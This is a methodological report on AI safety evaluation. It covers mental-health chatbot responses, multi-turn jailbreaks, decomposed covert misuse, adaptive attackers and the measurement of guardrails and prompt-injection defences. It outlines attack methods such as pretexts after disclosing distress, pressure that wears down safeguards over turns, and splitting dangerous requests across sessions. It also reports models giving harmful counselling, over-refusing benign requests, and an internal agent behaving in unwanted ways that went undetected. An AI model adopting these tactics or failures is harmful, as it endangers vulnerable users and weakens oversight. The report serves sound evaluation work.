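| Worried friend | The user has found a friend beside an empty packet | Tell them to call emergency services immediately and stay with the friend. Offer support for the user too |
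| Clinician or researcher | The user has signed in to a hospital's own tool | Give the toxicity information that the hospital's policy allows |
| Person using distress as a pretext | The user claims an emergency but ignores the emergency contacts and keeps demanding an exact number | Repeat the emergency contacts and still give no number |

The chatbot does not have to decide whether the distress is real, because the supportive answer is right for someone in danger and gives nothing harmful to someone who is pretending.

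People at risk may also use a pretext. Zuromski and colleagues describe a test in which the simulated user disclosed a high risk of suicide or self-harm, then presented the next questions as hypothetical or academic. Most of the models soon gave enough information to answer the original question. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) notes that an ordinary request can mean something different after signs of distress.

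Often the system knows nothing about the sender. With $A(x, c)$ again as the set of acceptable responses, a cautious policy requires a response that is acceptable in every plausible context:

$$r \in \bigcap_{c \in C} A(x, c)$$

Here $C$ is the set of plausible contexts. In the tablets example, the chatbot could avoid giving a number, tell the user to contact emergency services or a poison centre if anyone may have taken too many, and ask what has happened. This works for the person at risk, the friend and the pretender. A clinician gets less than they wanted, so the policy for a public chatbot has to state that referring clinicians to a poison centre or medical reference is acceptable. Without that statement, no response is correct in every context.

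Testers can send the same message in each context and check whether the answer changes as it should. They also need messages that suggest a moderate risk. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of earlier studies, found that chatbots matched clinical judgement reasonably well when the risk was very low or very high, but did badly in between. A test with only obvious cases would miss this weakness.

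### Refusals based on psychology

Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) tried to make refusals supportive in *PSYCHOSAFE*. They wrote 14 responses using established methods such as Psychological First Aid, and matched them to 8,019 prompts about suicide and self-harm, sexual crimes, drugs, weapons and violence. Each response has four parts: a gentle refusal, a calming or self-help step, a referral to outside help and a short supportive closing.

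They then tried to make an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, answer like this, either with a system prompt that explained the method or by training it further on the examples. A judge model scored the answers to 500 other prompts, 100 from each topic. The table compares the results, with technique and relevance scored from 1 to 5.

| Version | Refused | Psychological technique | Named outside help | Relevance | Overall score |
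|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system prompt | 90.6% | 3.38 | 64.8% | 3.90 | 71.9 |
| PsychoSafe system prompt | 96.0% | 4.56 | 95.2% | 4.52 | 92.0 |
| PsychoSafe training, ordinary prompt | 100.0% | 3.86 | 99.8% | 3.37 | 82.7 |

The PsychoSafe prompt raised the overall score by 20 points, or 28.1% in relative terms. The relative gains were 46.8% for naming outside help and 34.8% for psychological technique. The model already refused most of these requests, so a test that counted only refusals would have missed nearly all of the improvement.

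The trained model refused every request and almost always named outside help, but its answers became less relevant. It treated some factual or harmless messages as crises, and mistook some victims and witnesses for people planning to do harm. A chatbot that urges a victim of violence to reflect on their behaviour when they ask for help has failed them, even though its answer gets full marks for refusing and naming a helpline.

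The overall score is the average of the four criteria, converted to a common scale, so good support can make up for harmful detail. An answer that complied with a dangerous request but got full marks on the other three criteria would score 75, more than the average for the ordinary prompt. Bentley and colleagues' rubric avoids this problem within each of its five areas by using the most serious error to set the rating. Testers can apply the same rule to the whole answer, so that any harmful detail makes it a failure.

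But the PsychoSafe prompt also raised the refusal rate from 12.4% to 24.0% on a separate set of harmless requests that sound alarming. Barmina and colleagues tested only single messages in English, with resources for the United States and the United Kingdom, and did not measure whether the answers helped anyone.

### Harm without dangerous information

A chatbot can harm a vulnerable person without giving any instructions. *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a client who believes that herbal supplements work as well as prescribed antidepressants and would rather take them. The chatbot, acting as a counsellor, replies that some people do prefer natural approaches. The client could take this as approval to stop their medication.

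Lee and colleagues classify such harms by the chatbot's role. It can be a perpetrator, instigator, facilitator or enabler, depending on whether the chatbot or the user first turns the conversation towards harm and how directly the chatbot contributes. They combine these four roles with seven kinds of harm, such as blaming the client, making them doubt their own perceptions or encouraging them to depend on the chatbot. This gives 28 combinations to test.

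A language model played the clients, using 58 psychological profiles, in conversations of up to ten turns. If the chatbot did nothing harmful, the system revised the client's approach and tried again, up to five times. The eight chatbots failed in 91.4% to 99.7% of cases. Without the revisions, the range was 52.9% to 87.3%.

The refusal rate was a poor measure of safety. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused or redirected the client in 85.9% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 3.8%, but both had a failure rate of 97.0%. Lee and colleagues point out that a refusal in counselling may be a way of avoiding the client's problem.

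The failure rates are much less certain. The judge rated harm from 1 to 5, and a rating of 2 or above counted as a failure, even though the judge's instructions defined 2 as "minimal concern". Two human experts agreed with the judge fairly often, but their kappa scores were only 0.33 and 0.39. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A second judge model agreed with the first on only 41% to 62% of the answers, depending on the chatbot. The study gives good reason to test for these harms, but its percentages are not reliable estimates of how often they occur.

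### Failures without an attack

People who need help usually write plainly and have no reason to use a jailbreak. A report that covers only attacks can therefore miss the failures that affect them most. The MLCommons benchmark tested both plain requests and jailbreaks, and Maple and colleagues give the results for each kind of harm.

| Kind of harm | Unsafe answers to plain requests | Unsafe answers under attack | Difference |
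|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06% | 16.05% | 1.99 points |
| Violent crime | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 points |
| All eleven kinds | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 points |

Under attack, the unsafe rates for suicide and self-harm and for violent crime are similar. On plain requests, the rate for suicide and self-harm is nine times the rate for violent crime. A report that gave only the difference between plain requests and attacks would make suicide and self-harm look like one of the strongest areas, but the difference is small mainly because the systems already did badly without an attack.

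The samples are small. Each rate is based on 192 answers, from 24 requests and eight systems, so 14.06% is 27 answers and 1.56% is 3. Maple and colleagues also chose requests that at least two of 12 systems had answered unsafely, so the rates do not apply to ordinary messages about suicide. The judge's tendency to flag safe answers may have raised the 14.06%. That figure also does not count people whom a system turned away, because clear refusals always pass.

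OpenAI's 2025 figures use a broader definition of correct behaviour, which includes guiding people to professional help. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an automated test rated 91% of the updated GPT-5's answers compliant, up from 77% for the previous version. In a sample of 630, clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o.

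OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built its tests around cases its existing models handled badly, so the error rates do not represent normal use. This choice may also exaggerate the new model's improvement, because selecting requests that one model handles badly makes that model look worse than others.

Relative improvements are hard to interpret without the starting rate. In its 2026 update, OpenAI reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, which could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

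### When clinicians disagree

One objection to any rubric is that experts disagree about what a good answer looks like. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) provides strong evidence for this. After a 90-minute training session, three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot answers on eight qualities. The reliability of their ratings ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and researchers usually consider anything below 0.40 poor. Answers about suicide and self-harm were among the most disputed.

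Interviews showed that the psychiatrists had different priorities. One looked first for anything that could hurt the user. Another worried that a cold but safe answer would make the person close the chat, and the third emphasised culture and the user's circumstances. They disagreed most about whether an answer made the limits of AI clear. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2 out of 5 on this, because they reserved high marks for answers in which the chatbot explicitly said it was an AI and not a professional. Another thought it was enough for the chatbot to suggest professional help.

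Bentley and colleagues found much better agreement. Three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations, and all three gave the same rating in 74.7% of cases. Their Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.77, compared with 0.15 for Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists. OpenAI's clinicians were in between, with agreement of 71% to 77%, uncorrected for chance, on whether an answer was desirable.

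The rubric probably explains part of the difference. Bentley and colleagues' clinicians filled in a form with 30 specific items, while Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists used general five-point scales. But the clinicians also received feedback after each batch of 30 conversations, and all of them worked for Spring Health, the mental health company that employs most of the study's authors. They may have learned to apply one organisation's view consistently. Jafari and colleagues deliberately chose psychiatrists with different backgrounds.

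When raters disagree, testers can still report a result, but they have reason to publish more detail. If one psychiatrist gives an answer 4 and another gives it 2, the average of 3 represents neither opinion. Testers can publish the rubric, each rater's scores and the reasons for major disagreements. On the disputed question about AI limits, they can report one result under a rule that requires an explicit reminder and another under a rule that accepts a referral. A hospital or school can then use the result that fits its policy.

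The same detail helps readers assess a judge model. Bentley and colleagues' judge agreed closely with the clinicians' majority ratings, with an alpha of 0.81. The preprint of *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) breaks down its errors over 1,350 comparisons with individual clinicians. In 4.5% of them, the judge missed a high potential for harm that the clinician had identified, and in 3.9% it flagged one that the clinician had not.

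Other models may rate replies too highly because of their kind tone. *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2025) tested whether three models could distinguish appropriate from inappropriate replies to people with suicidal thoughts. Zuromski and colleagues report that models in this kind of research overrated warm replies that experts considered clinically wrong. Testers should therefore include some warm but harmful answers when they check a judge.

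### What to report about help-seeking requests

| Field | What to state |
|---|---|
| Requests | Number for each topic, such as suicide, abuse and eating disorders, and for each level of risk |
| Senders | Results for people at risk, worried friends, professionals and people using a pretext, and whether the test sent the same message in each context |
| Rubric | Full text, who wrote it, and any involvement of clinicians or people with experience of the problem |
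| Failures | Separate rates for harmful detail, bare refusals and other harm, such as blame or encouraging dependence, with severity |
| Elements | Result for each of the five elements, and how they combine into a verdict |
| Resources | Countries covered, and whether the testers checked that each service exists and suits the problem |
| Plain requests | Results without any attack next to the results under attack |
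| Access | Whether the testers used the public product or the API, and which safeguards were active |
| Selection | How the testers chose difficult cases, and the actual rates behind any relative improvement |
| Raters | Number, qualifications, employer and training of the human raters, and their agreement with each other and with any judge model |
| Disagreement | Scores from each rater, the most disputed parts of the rubric, and results under each competing rule |

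## How long the interaction lasts

Many of the tests described so far score one answer to one message. Real users often ask follow-up questions, come back the next day or leave an agent working for hours. The interaction horizon is how much of this longer use a test covers. It has four levels, which differ in what carries over from one step to the next.

| Level | What carries over | What a test with one message cannot show |
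|---|---|---|
| Turns in a conversation | Earlier messages and answers | Whether the system gives in after several refusals, or gives harmless-looking parts that add up to something harmful |
| Sessions with memory | Summaries or saved facts from earlier conversations | Whether the system connects a request with a warning sign from last week |
| Requests spread over accounts | Only what the provider can link | Whether someone can collect the pieces of a harmful answer without any one account looking suspicious |
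| Actions by an agent | Changed files, sent messages and other effects | Whether an action that looks safe causes harm several steps later |

Memory between sessions can make a system safer. In May 2026, OpenAI described updates that help ChatGPT detect risk that emerges over several conversations. NeuronFeed reports that in OpenAI's own tests across conversations, safe responses improved by a relative 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for threats to other people.

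An agent's use can differ greatly from its testing. OpenAI reported in 2026 that an internal model, designed to work on its own for very long periods, had behaved in unwanted ways that existing evaluations had not captured. Staff noticed because only a few people were using the model and OpenAI was monitoring it. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations based on what it had seen, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access.

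### The arithmetic of repeated turns

The formula for repeated attempts also applies to turns. If a system has a 0.5% chance of failing on each turn, and the turns are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 100 turns is

$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^{100} \approx 39\%$$

A company could send 1,000 single messages, find five failures and truthfully report that 99.5% of answers were safe, but at that rate about two in five 100-turn conversations would contain a failure. To bring that down to one in twenty, the company would need a failure rate of about 0.05% per turn. Showing this with 95% confidence would take nearly 6,000 single messages without a failure.

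The same calculation applies to false alarms. A filter that wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless messages would interrupt about 39% of harmless conversations that last 100 turns. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster, because a nurse who asks about overdoses all day will trigger the filter more often than someone planning a holiday. Clustering means that fewer conversations are interrupted, but the same people are interrupted repeatedly. Testers therefore need to report false alarms both per message and per conversation.

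### Failures plotted against turns

The failure rate may also change during a conversation. The table shows three imaginary systems that have almost the same results after 100 turns.

| Chance of failure on each turn | Failed by turn 1 | By turn 10 | By turn 50 | By turn 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% throughout | 0.5% | 4.9% | 22.2% | 39.4% |
| 0.1% for 50 turns, then 0.9% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 39.5% |
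| 0.9% for 50 turns, then 0.1% | 0.9% | 8.6% | 36.4% | 39.5% |

The system that starts at 0.1% would look by far the safest in a ten-turn test, but all three would look the same in a 100-turn test that reported only the final figure. A company whose customers rarely go beyond ten turns should prefer the system that starts at 0.1%, but it can only learn this from a curve of failures against turns.

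If $h_t$ is the chance that a conversation fails at turn $t$ after being safe until then, the share still safe after $T$ turns is

$$S(T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 - h_t)$$

Conversations often differ in length, which complicates the estimate. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), which tests models that handle both images and text, uses the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method from medical statistics. To estimate each $h_t$, the estimator divides the number of conversations that fail at turn $t$ by the number still running and safe just before that turn. The formula above then gives the share still safe.

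Suppose testers start 100 conversations. Ten fail at turn 3, another 30 end safely at turn 5, and 6 of the remaining 60 fail at turn 8. Dividing 16 failures by 100 conversations gives 16%, but this assumes that the 30 short conversations would have stayed safe. The estimator gives $1 - 0.9 \times 0.9$, or 19%, because it assumes that they would have failed at the same rate as the others. That assumption would be wrong if, for example, users left because the system had refused them.

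Failure-rate curves from real models have different shapes. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) gave models a simulated task in which they had to keep waiting instead of eating. GPT-4o-mini had a low failure rate almost throughout. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite failed mostly in the first two or three simulated minutes, while Llama-3.1-8B's failures peaked early and again after minute 14. The task tested consistency, not harm, but it shows that testers can't assume a constant failure rate.

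### Safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks its rules many messages later.

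Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured this kind of decline in three open models. They started each conversation with one of two harmful requests and had a second copy of the same model play a user who kept pressing for an answer. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled every reply. Depth counts messages from both sides, so "depth 101" is the assistant's 51st reply. The table gives the share of replies that the classifier labelled safe.

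| Model | Request | 1st answer | 6th answer | 51st answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical advice | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical advice | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical advice | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Most of the decline came within the first six answers, but it continued long after that. The simulated user's messages became safer over time, according to the classifier, while the assistant's answers became less safe. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier concessions in the conversation make further ones more likely. They also warn that the classifier can rate a message as safe even when the message still serves the harmful aim.

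The exact percentages come from only two requests and one classifier, so they may not apply elsewhere. They also measure something different from the curve described above, because these conversations continued after the first unsafe answer. The 15% for Gemma includes many conversations that had already failed, so it doesn't show how likely a conversation is to fail for the first time at that point.

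The rule for counting failures matters even in short conversations. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested 4,000 three-turn conversations with users who said they wanted to treat themselves. In 71.6% of them, at least one answer was unsafe. Of the 2,915 that began with a safe answer, 61.4% later included an unsafe one. Of the 2,521 conversations with an unsafe answer at the second turn, 495 had a safe answer at the third. Scoring only the last answer would have missed the unsafe answers in those 495 conversations, although the user had already received usable guidance.

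First answers were also a poor basis for ranking the models. One model was unsafe less often than GPT-5.4 Mini on the first turn (25.8% against 33.8%), but when its first answer was safe, it failed later 96.2% of the time, compared with 70.9% for GPT-5.4 Mini.

*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found that answers to benign questions were mostly stable over repeated follow-ups, but several models' answers about self-harm, family problems, sexual content and health got worse.

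OpenAI has since reported that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. Readers need to know whether that figure refers to individual answers or whole conversations. If 95% of answers are correct and errors are independent, about 64% of 20-answer conversations contain at least one error.

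### Harm that builds up from small requests

A conversation can produce something harmful even if the system never gives in to pressure, because each answer contributes a part. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2026) tests this with a benchmark called HarmAmp. Each of its 432 malicious scenarios has a goal that needs at least three stages of work and more help than a web search would provide. In 63.7% of them, the system supplies knowledge or skills that the user lacks. In the others, it turns information about a target into a plan, or adapts a harmful scheme to many targets.

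Guo and colleagues presented 132 of these goals both as a single message that stated the whole goal and as a conversation in which a simulated user followed a plan of about four steps.

| Model | Harmful answer, one message | Harmful answer, conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.85% | 86.36% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.76% | 42.42% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.00% | 14.39% |

GPT-5-mini would have scored perfectly on a test with single messages. Comparing single messages with the conversation doesn't isolate the effect of accumulation, though, because in the conversation the user also had several chances to get a harmful answer and stated the goal less openly.

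HarmAmp also has benign conversations, and false alarms add up quickly in them even though they were planned to last only about four steps. When Guo and colleagues added the filter gpt-oss-safeguard to Llama and had it check each user message, the share of malicious conversations with a harmful answer fell from 86% to 30%. But the filter intervened on 23% of turns in benign conversations, and the share of those conversations with an unnecessary refusal rose from 9% to 55%.

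The filter could see the whole conversation up to that point, so access to the history was not enough. Guo and colleagues trained a monitor, TrajSafe, to predict where a conversation is heading and ask about the user's purpose or redirect the answer. It reduced harmful conversations to 10%, but 12% of benign ones had unnecessary refusals. They have not tested it against attackers who know how it works, and HarmAmp covers only single sessions.

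A user can also spread the parts over separate conversations. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 50 multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, chosen because well-guarded models refused them and weaker, unguarded models usually got them wrong. An attacker used a weak model to combine a strong model's answers to innocuous-looking requests.

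When the attacker asked directly, GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the questions correctly. The best of the ordinary jailbreaks raised this to 18.7%, and spreading the task over separate requests raised it to 50.6%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, spreading the task raised the rate from 3.0% to 46.0%, though one of the jailbreaks did equally well. Some of these correct answers may be lucky guesses, but the weak model on its own did little better than chance.

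Brown and colleagues also tested how well filters could detect these requests, using AUC, where guessing scores 0.5. Llama Guard 3, checking one request at a time, scored 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks but 0.60 on the spread-out requests. Training it on the same kind of spread-out request raised the 0.60 to 0.76.

One defence keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and judges them together. With a larger model as the judge, the score rose from 0.71 to 0.86. The defence raised more false alarms when harmful requests made up a small part of a user's activity. It also assumes that the provider can trace every request to one user, so the result doesn't apply to someone who uses several accounts. A report that claims protection against distributed misuse has to state this assumption.

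Agents present the same problem, because an action that is harmless when taken may make a later step dangerous. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested guards that predict an action's consequences before the agent carries it out. Blocking actions predicted to be risky made all four models follow safety rules better in office-style tasks, but used about six times as much text processing. In simulated household tasks, the results were mixed.

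The predictions became much less reliable further into the future. Even when Zhao and colleagues checked the prediction for an individual action, agents broke safety rules later in the task. Testers therefore need to score the whole task as well as each action.

### An attacker with memory and a system without one

A long test can consist of many separate conversations. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a paper for that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, let the attacker start a new session for every attempt. The attacker, a language model, had access to all its earlier attempts and the answers to them, while the system under attack had no memory of earlier sessions.

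The benchmark has 21 scenarios. In one, the system summarises reviews of a scientific paper and the attacker controls the authors' reply to the reviewers. The attack succeeds if the system accepts a paper that it should reject. Jain and colleagues used three models as both attackers and defenders. They ran each combination five times per scenario, for a total of 945 runs, and stopped each run when the attack succeeded or after 15 rounds.

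| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

If the first-round success rate of 0.3% had stayed constant, about 5% of the runs would have succeeded within 15 rounds, less than half the actual figure. The totals imply that the rate rose to about 1.7% per round in the second and third rounds, then fell to between 0.5% and 0.8%. Each run ended at its first success, so the easiest cases dropped out and the harder ones remained, and the fall therefore doesn't mean that the systems became more careful. The share of runs that had succeeded was still rising at round 15, the limit Jain and colleagues chose because of computing costs.

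The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives a range of 8.3% to 19.0% for 15 rounds, while the later full text gives the 7.9% to 16.8% shown here. The number of successes depends on which automatic check is used. There are 108 under the main check and 152 under a broader one that counts forbidden text anywhere in the output.

### More turns or more tries

Attacks may succeed more often in long conversations partly because the attacker gets more tries. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports that an automated attack succeeded 35% of the time in one turn and 86% within five, and attributes the increase to gradual steering and weakening defences. But five independent tries with a 35% chance each would succeed at least once up to 88% of the time, so the four extra tries could account for the whole increase.

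*M2S* (2025) converted multi-turn jailbreaks into single messages and found that these worked about as well as the original conversations, and sometimes better. This is another reason to doubt that the back-and-forth is essential, and it suggests that the content matters more. However, someone first had to find conversations that worked, and the experiment did not compare them with an equal number of separate tries.

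*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the limits on an attack affect its success rate. It ran five published multi-turn attacks on 159 harmful requests, first with up to 50 messages each, roughly as the attacks' inventors intended, and then with at most 10 messages, no restarts and three retries per turn. The table gives the success rates against GPT-5.

| Attack | Up to 50 messages | Up to 10 messages |
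|---|---|---|
| CoA | 81.1% | 45.9% |
| FITD | 71.1% | 65.4% |
| XTeaming | 56.6% | 31.8% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% |

The success rates of three of the attacks fell by 20 to 35 percentage points, while Crescendo's did not fall. Zhang and colleagues conclude that success rates partly measure how much searching the testers allowed. They therefore recommend reporting the limits on turns, retries, restarts and total messages, since an attack limited to "five turns" may involve dozens of messages if retries are unlimited.

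To settle the question, testers have to give every attacker the same number of attempts and vary only what each side remembers.

| Test, with equal numbers of messages | Attacker sees earlier answers | System sees earlier messages |
|---|---|---|
| Separate single messages | No | No |
| New session for each message | Yes | No |
| One continuous conversation | Yes | Yes |

If attacks succeed more often in new sessions than as separate messages, the attacker is learning from the answers. If they succeed more often in one conversation than in new sessions, the context is weakening the system. If all three success rates are the same, extra turns help only by giving the attacker more tries.

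Jain and colleagues ran two comparisons on a few scenarios. With 15 attempts each, attackers who could see earlier answers succeeded in 13 of 36 runs. Those who couldn't see them never succeeded, so more attempts alone don't explain the result. But letting the system remember the conversation reduced successful attacks from 31 of 54 runs to 17, and to 8 when the researchers also adapted the attacker's instructions to a continuous conversation.

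The tasks were different, so this result may not contradict the decline that Salmani and Lewis found. A system that remembers earlier attempts can recognise a repeated attempt to slip false information into a document. In a chat about a harmful topic, it may instead build on what it has already conceded. Both samples are small, and neither result supports a general rule that long conversations weaken defences.

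Some models resist attacks better over several turns than in single messages. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) compared 15 commercial models for Cisco, which sells AI security products and so has an interest in showing that models need extra protection. Attack success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% with single messages and from 7.89% to 88.30% over several turns. Over several turns, the rate rose from 18.10% to 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4. It fell for all three Amazon Nova models, and Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn rate of the 15.

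Conley and Chang used 2,006 single prompts and an average of about 466 multi-turn attacks per model, with different techniques in each test. The difference between a model's two scores may therefore come from the techniques rather than the number of turns. Their results are good evidence that a single-message score cannot replace a multi-turn one, but weaker evidence of why the two differ.

One kind of attack can also account for most of an average success rate. *APort Vault* (2026) tested whether attackers could get an AI agent to make unauthorised payments. Across the seven kinds of attack it lists, 10 of about 38,000 single-turn attempts succeeded, compared with 130 of about 36,000 multi-turn ones. But 112 of the 130 multi-turn successes came from one category, forged receipts. Without that category, the success rate was about 0.02% for single-turn attempts and 0.05% for multi-turn ones,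 compared with about 0.03% and 0.36% when it is included.

Defences trained on long conversations need the same breakdown. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on five kinds of multi-turn attack. One version gave safe answers in 98.8% of conversations based on the same source of requests as its training, but in only 58.5% of a set of human-written jailbreaks. The description "tested on multi-turn attacks" would not distinguish between these two results. The model's refusals of harmless requests on the XSTest benchmark also rose, from 10.0% to 20.4%.

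### What to report about the interaction

| Field | What to state |
|---|---|
| Level | Whether the test covered turns, sessions, accounts or agent actions, and which of these it left out |
| Length | Maximum and typical length, whether a "turn" means one message or a message and its answer, and how this compares with real use |
| System's state | What the system kept between steps: full conversation, summaries, saved memories, files or nothing |
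| Attacker's state | Whether the attacker could see earlier attempts, answers and scores |
| Linked requests | Whether the defence could connect requests from different sessions or accounts, and what identification it relied on |
| User | Whether a fixed script, a language model or a person wrote the messages, and whether they reacted to the answers |
| Stopping rule | First failure, first refusal, a fixed length or the user's choice, and how many conversations ended early for other reasons |
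| Counting rule | Whether a failure means any unsafe answer, an unsafe last answer or a harmful overall result |
| Curve | Share of conversations that had failed by several lengths, such as 1, 5, 10 and 50 turns, with the number still running at each |
| False alarms | Rate per message and per conversation, at the same lengths |
| Tries | Limits on retries, restarts and total messages, and the result of an equal number of separate single messages |
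| Breakdown | Results for each kind of attack and topic, for single messages and for longer interactions |

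## Comparison systems, judges and uncertainty

Testers can credit a defence with refusals that the model would have made anyway, as with the blunt requests in Karne's test of monitors. This can happen even when they have settled the requests, attacks, policy and length of the interaction. Suppose testers send a chatbot 100 harmful requests. Without a filter, the model refuses 90. The company then adds a filter that flags 88 of the 100, and advertises that the filter catches 88% of harmful requests. The table shows how the model's refusals and the filter's flags overlap.

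| | Model alone refuses | Model alone gives harmful help | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Filter flags the request** | 86 | 2 | 88 |
| **Filter lets it through** | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The filter prevents 2 of the 10 remaining failures, so the attack success rate falls from 10% to 8%. The same filter would prevent far more failures with a weaker model. If the model refused only 50 of the 100 requests, the filter would miss at most 12 of the 50 failures and stop at least 38. The filter's supplier therefore can't promise every customer the same reduction in attack success rate.

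Testers can fill in this table for an input filter with one run of the model, because the filter doesn't change the model. They run the model without the filter, record what the filter would have done with each request, and combine the results. If the defence changes the model itself, as safety training does, they have to run both versions, preferably several times, because a model's answers vary between runs. A second table, for benign requests, shows how many over-refusals the defence adds. If the filter flags five benign requests and the model would have refused three of them anyway, the filter adds two over-refusals.

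### Refusals credited to a guardrail

In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured how many of a protected system's refusals came from its filter. When a filter blocks a request, it returns a fixed message and the model never answers, so testers can count the filter's refusals exactly and attribute the rest to the model. They can do this from saved responses without rerunning the tests.

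The main experiment put the text filter WildGuard in front of two open models that accept both text and images. Each combination of model and attack used 100 harmful requests. The rows of this table differed only in what the filter could read.

| What the filter read | Filter's refusals | Model's refusals | Filter's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless text, with the harmful request in an image | 0 | All of them | 0% |
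| The disguised request that the attacker sent | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

In real use, a filter receives only the disguised version of a request. Testers also have the plain version in their dataset, and if they pass that to the filter by mistake, the filter looks almost perfect. Attack success was 25% to 48% when the filter was given the disguised requests and 1% when it was given the plain ones. For another defence, ECSO, the largest reduction in attack success fell from 63 percentage points to 3 when ECSO was given only what the attacker had sent.

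Zhang and colleagues traced the mistake to software with a single field for the prompt, which can't distinguish the attacker's message from the original request. They found the same flaw in four other published test programs, so researchers who reuse such code unchanged may repeat the mistake without noticing.

A filter that accounts for a high share of refusals doesn't necessarily prevent much harm. In the example with 100 requests, the protected system refuses 92. The filter accounts for 88 of these (96%) but prevents only two failures. Zhang and colleagues also distinguish between a filter's share of refusals and the harm it prevents.

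Their tests with images show that a model's own refusals can hide the fact that a filter is doing nothing, so testers need both the filter's share of refusals and a run without the filter. On InternVL3-8B, 91 of 100 responses were refusals with a text-only filter and 100 with a filter that could read images, but the text-only filter had blocked nothing, and all 91 refusals came from the model. On Pixtral-12B, which rarely refuses these requests by itself, attack success was 60% with no filter, 59% and 61% with two text-only filters, and 2% with the filter that reads images.

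### Matching the runs with and without the defence

A comparison system is useful only if it faces the same test as the defended one. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) reanalysed published tests of agents that load files containing an attacker's instructions. The tests covered four defences: asking the user for confirmation, denying network access, auditing code before running it, and checking the plan a second time. With each defence, no attacks succeeded in 130 runs. Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 50.5% of 1,342 runs.

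This looks like complete protection, but the defended runs were mostly of a kind in which attacks rarely worked.

| Type of run | Undefended runs | Undefended attack success | Runs with each defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn | 822 | 70.2% | 10 |
| Single-turn | 250 | 23.2% | 60 |
| Not recorded | 270 | 15.9% | 60 |

If the undefended tests had the same mix of runs as the defended ones, their attack success rate would be about 23%, less than half the published figure. Matching the model and the attack as well leaves even less evidence. In one group, no attack succeeded in 30 defended single-turn runs or in 30 comparable undefended ones. Bhatti and Vaddina were left with ten defended runs in which an attack would have had a chance without the defence. Zero successes in ten runs is compatible with a true success rate as high as 30.8%.

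The defences may still work, but these runs are weak evidence of how well they work. It is also unclear what stopped the attacks. None of the 520 defended runs showed signs of a technical block, such as a refused network connection, and some contained remarks about the policy. The agents may have read the policy and declined.

Poorly matched comparisons can also make a useful defence look harmful. In AgentDojo data, one defence appeared to raise attack success to 41.7% because the defended runs used a single type of attack and the undefended runs used fifteen. When Bhatti and Vaddina compared runs with the same type of attack, every defence reduced attack success. The best one cut it from 47.7% to 6.8% on GPT-4o.

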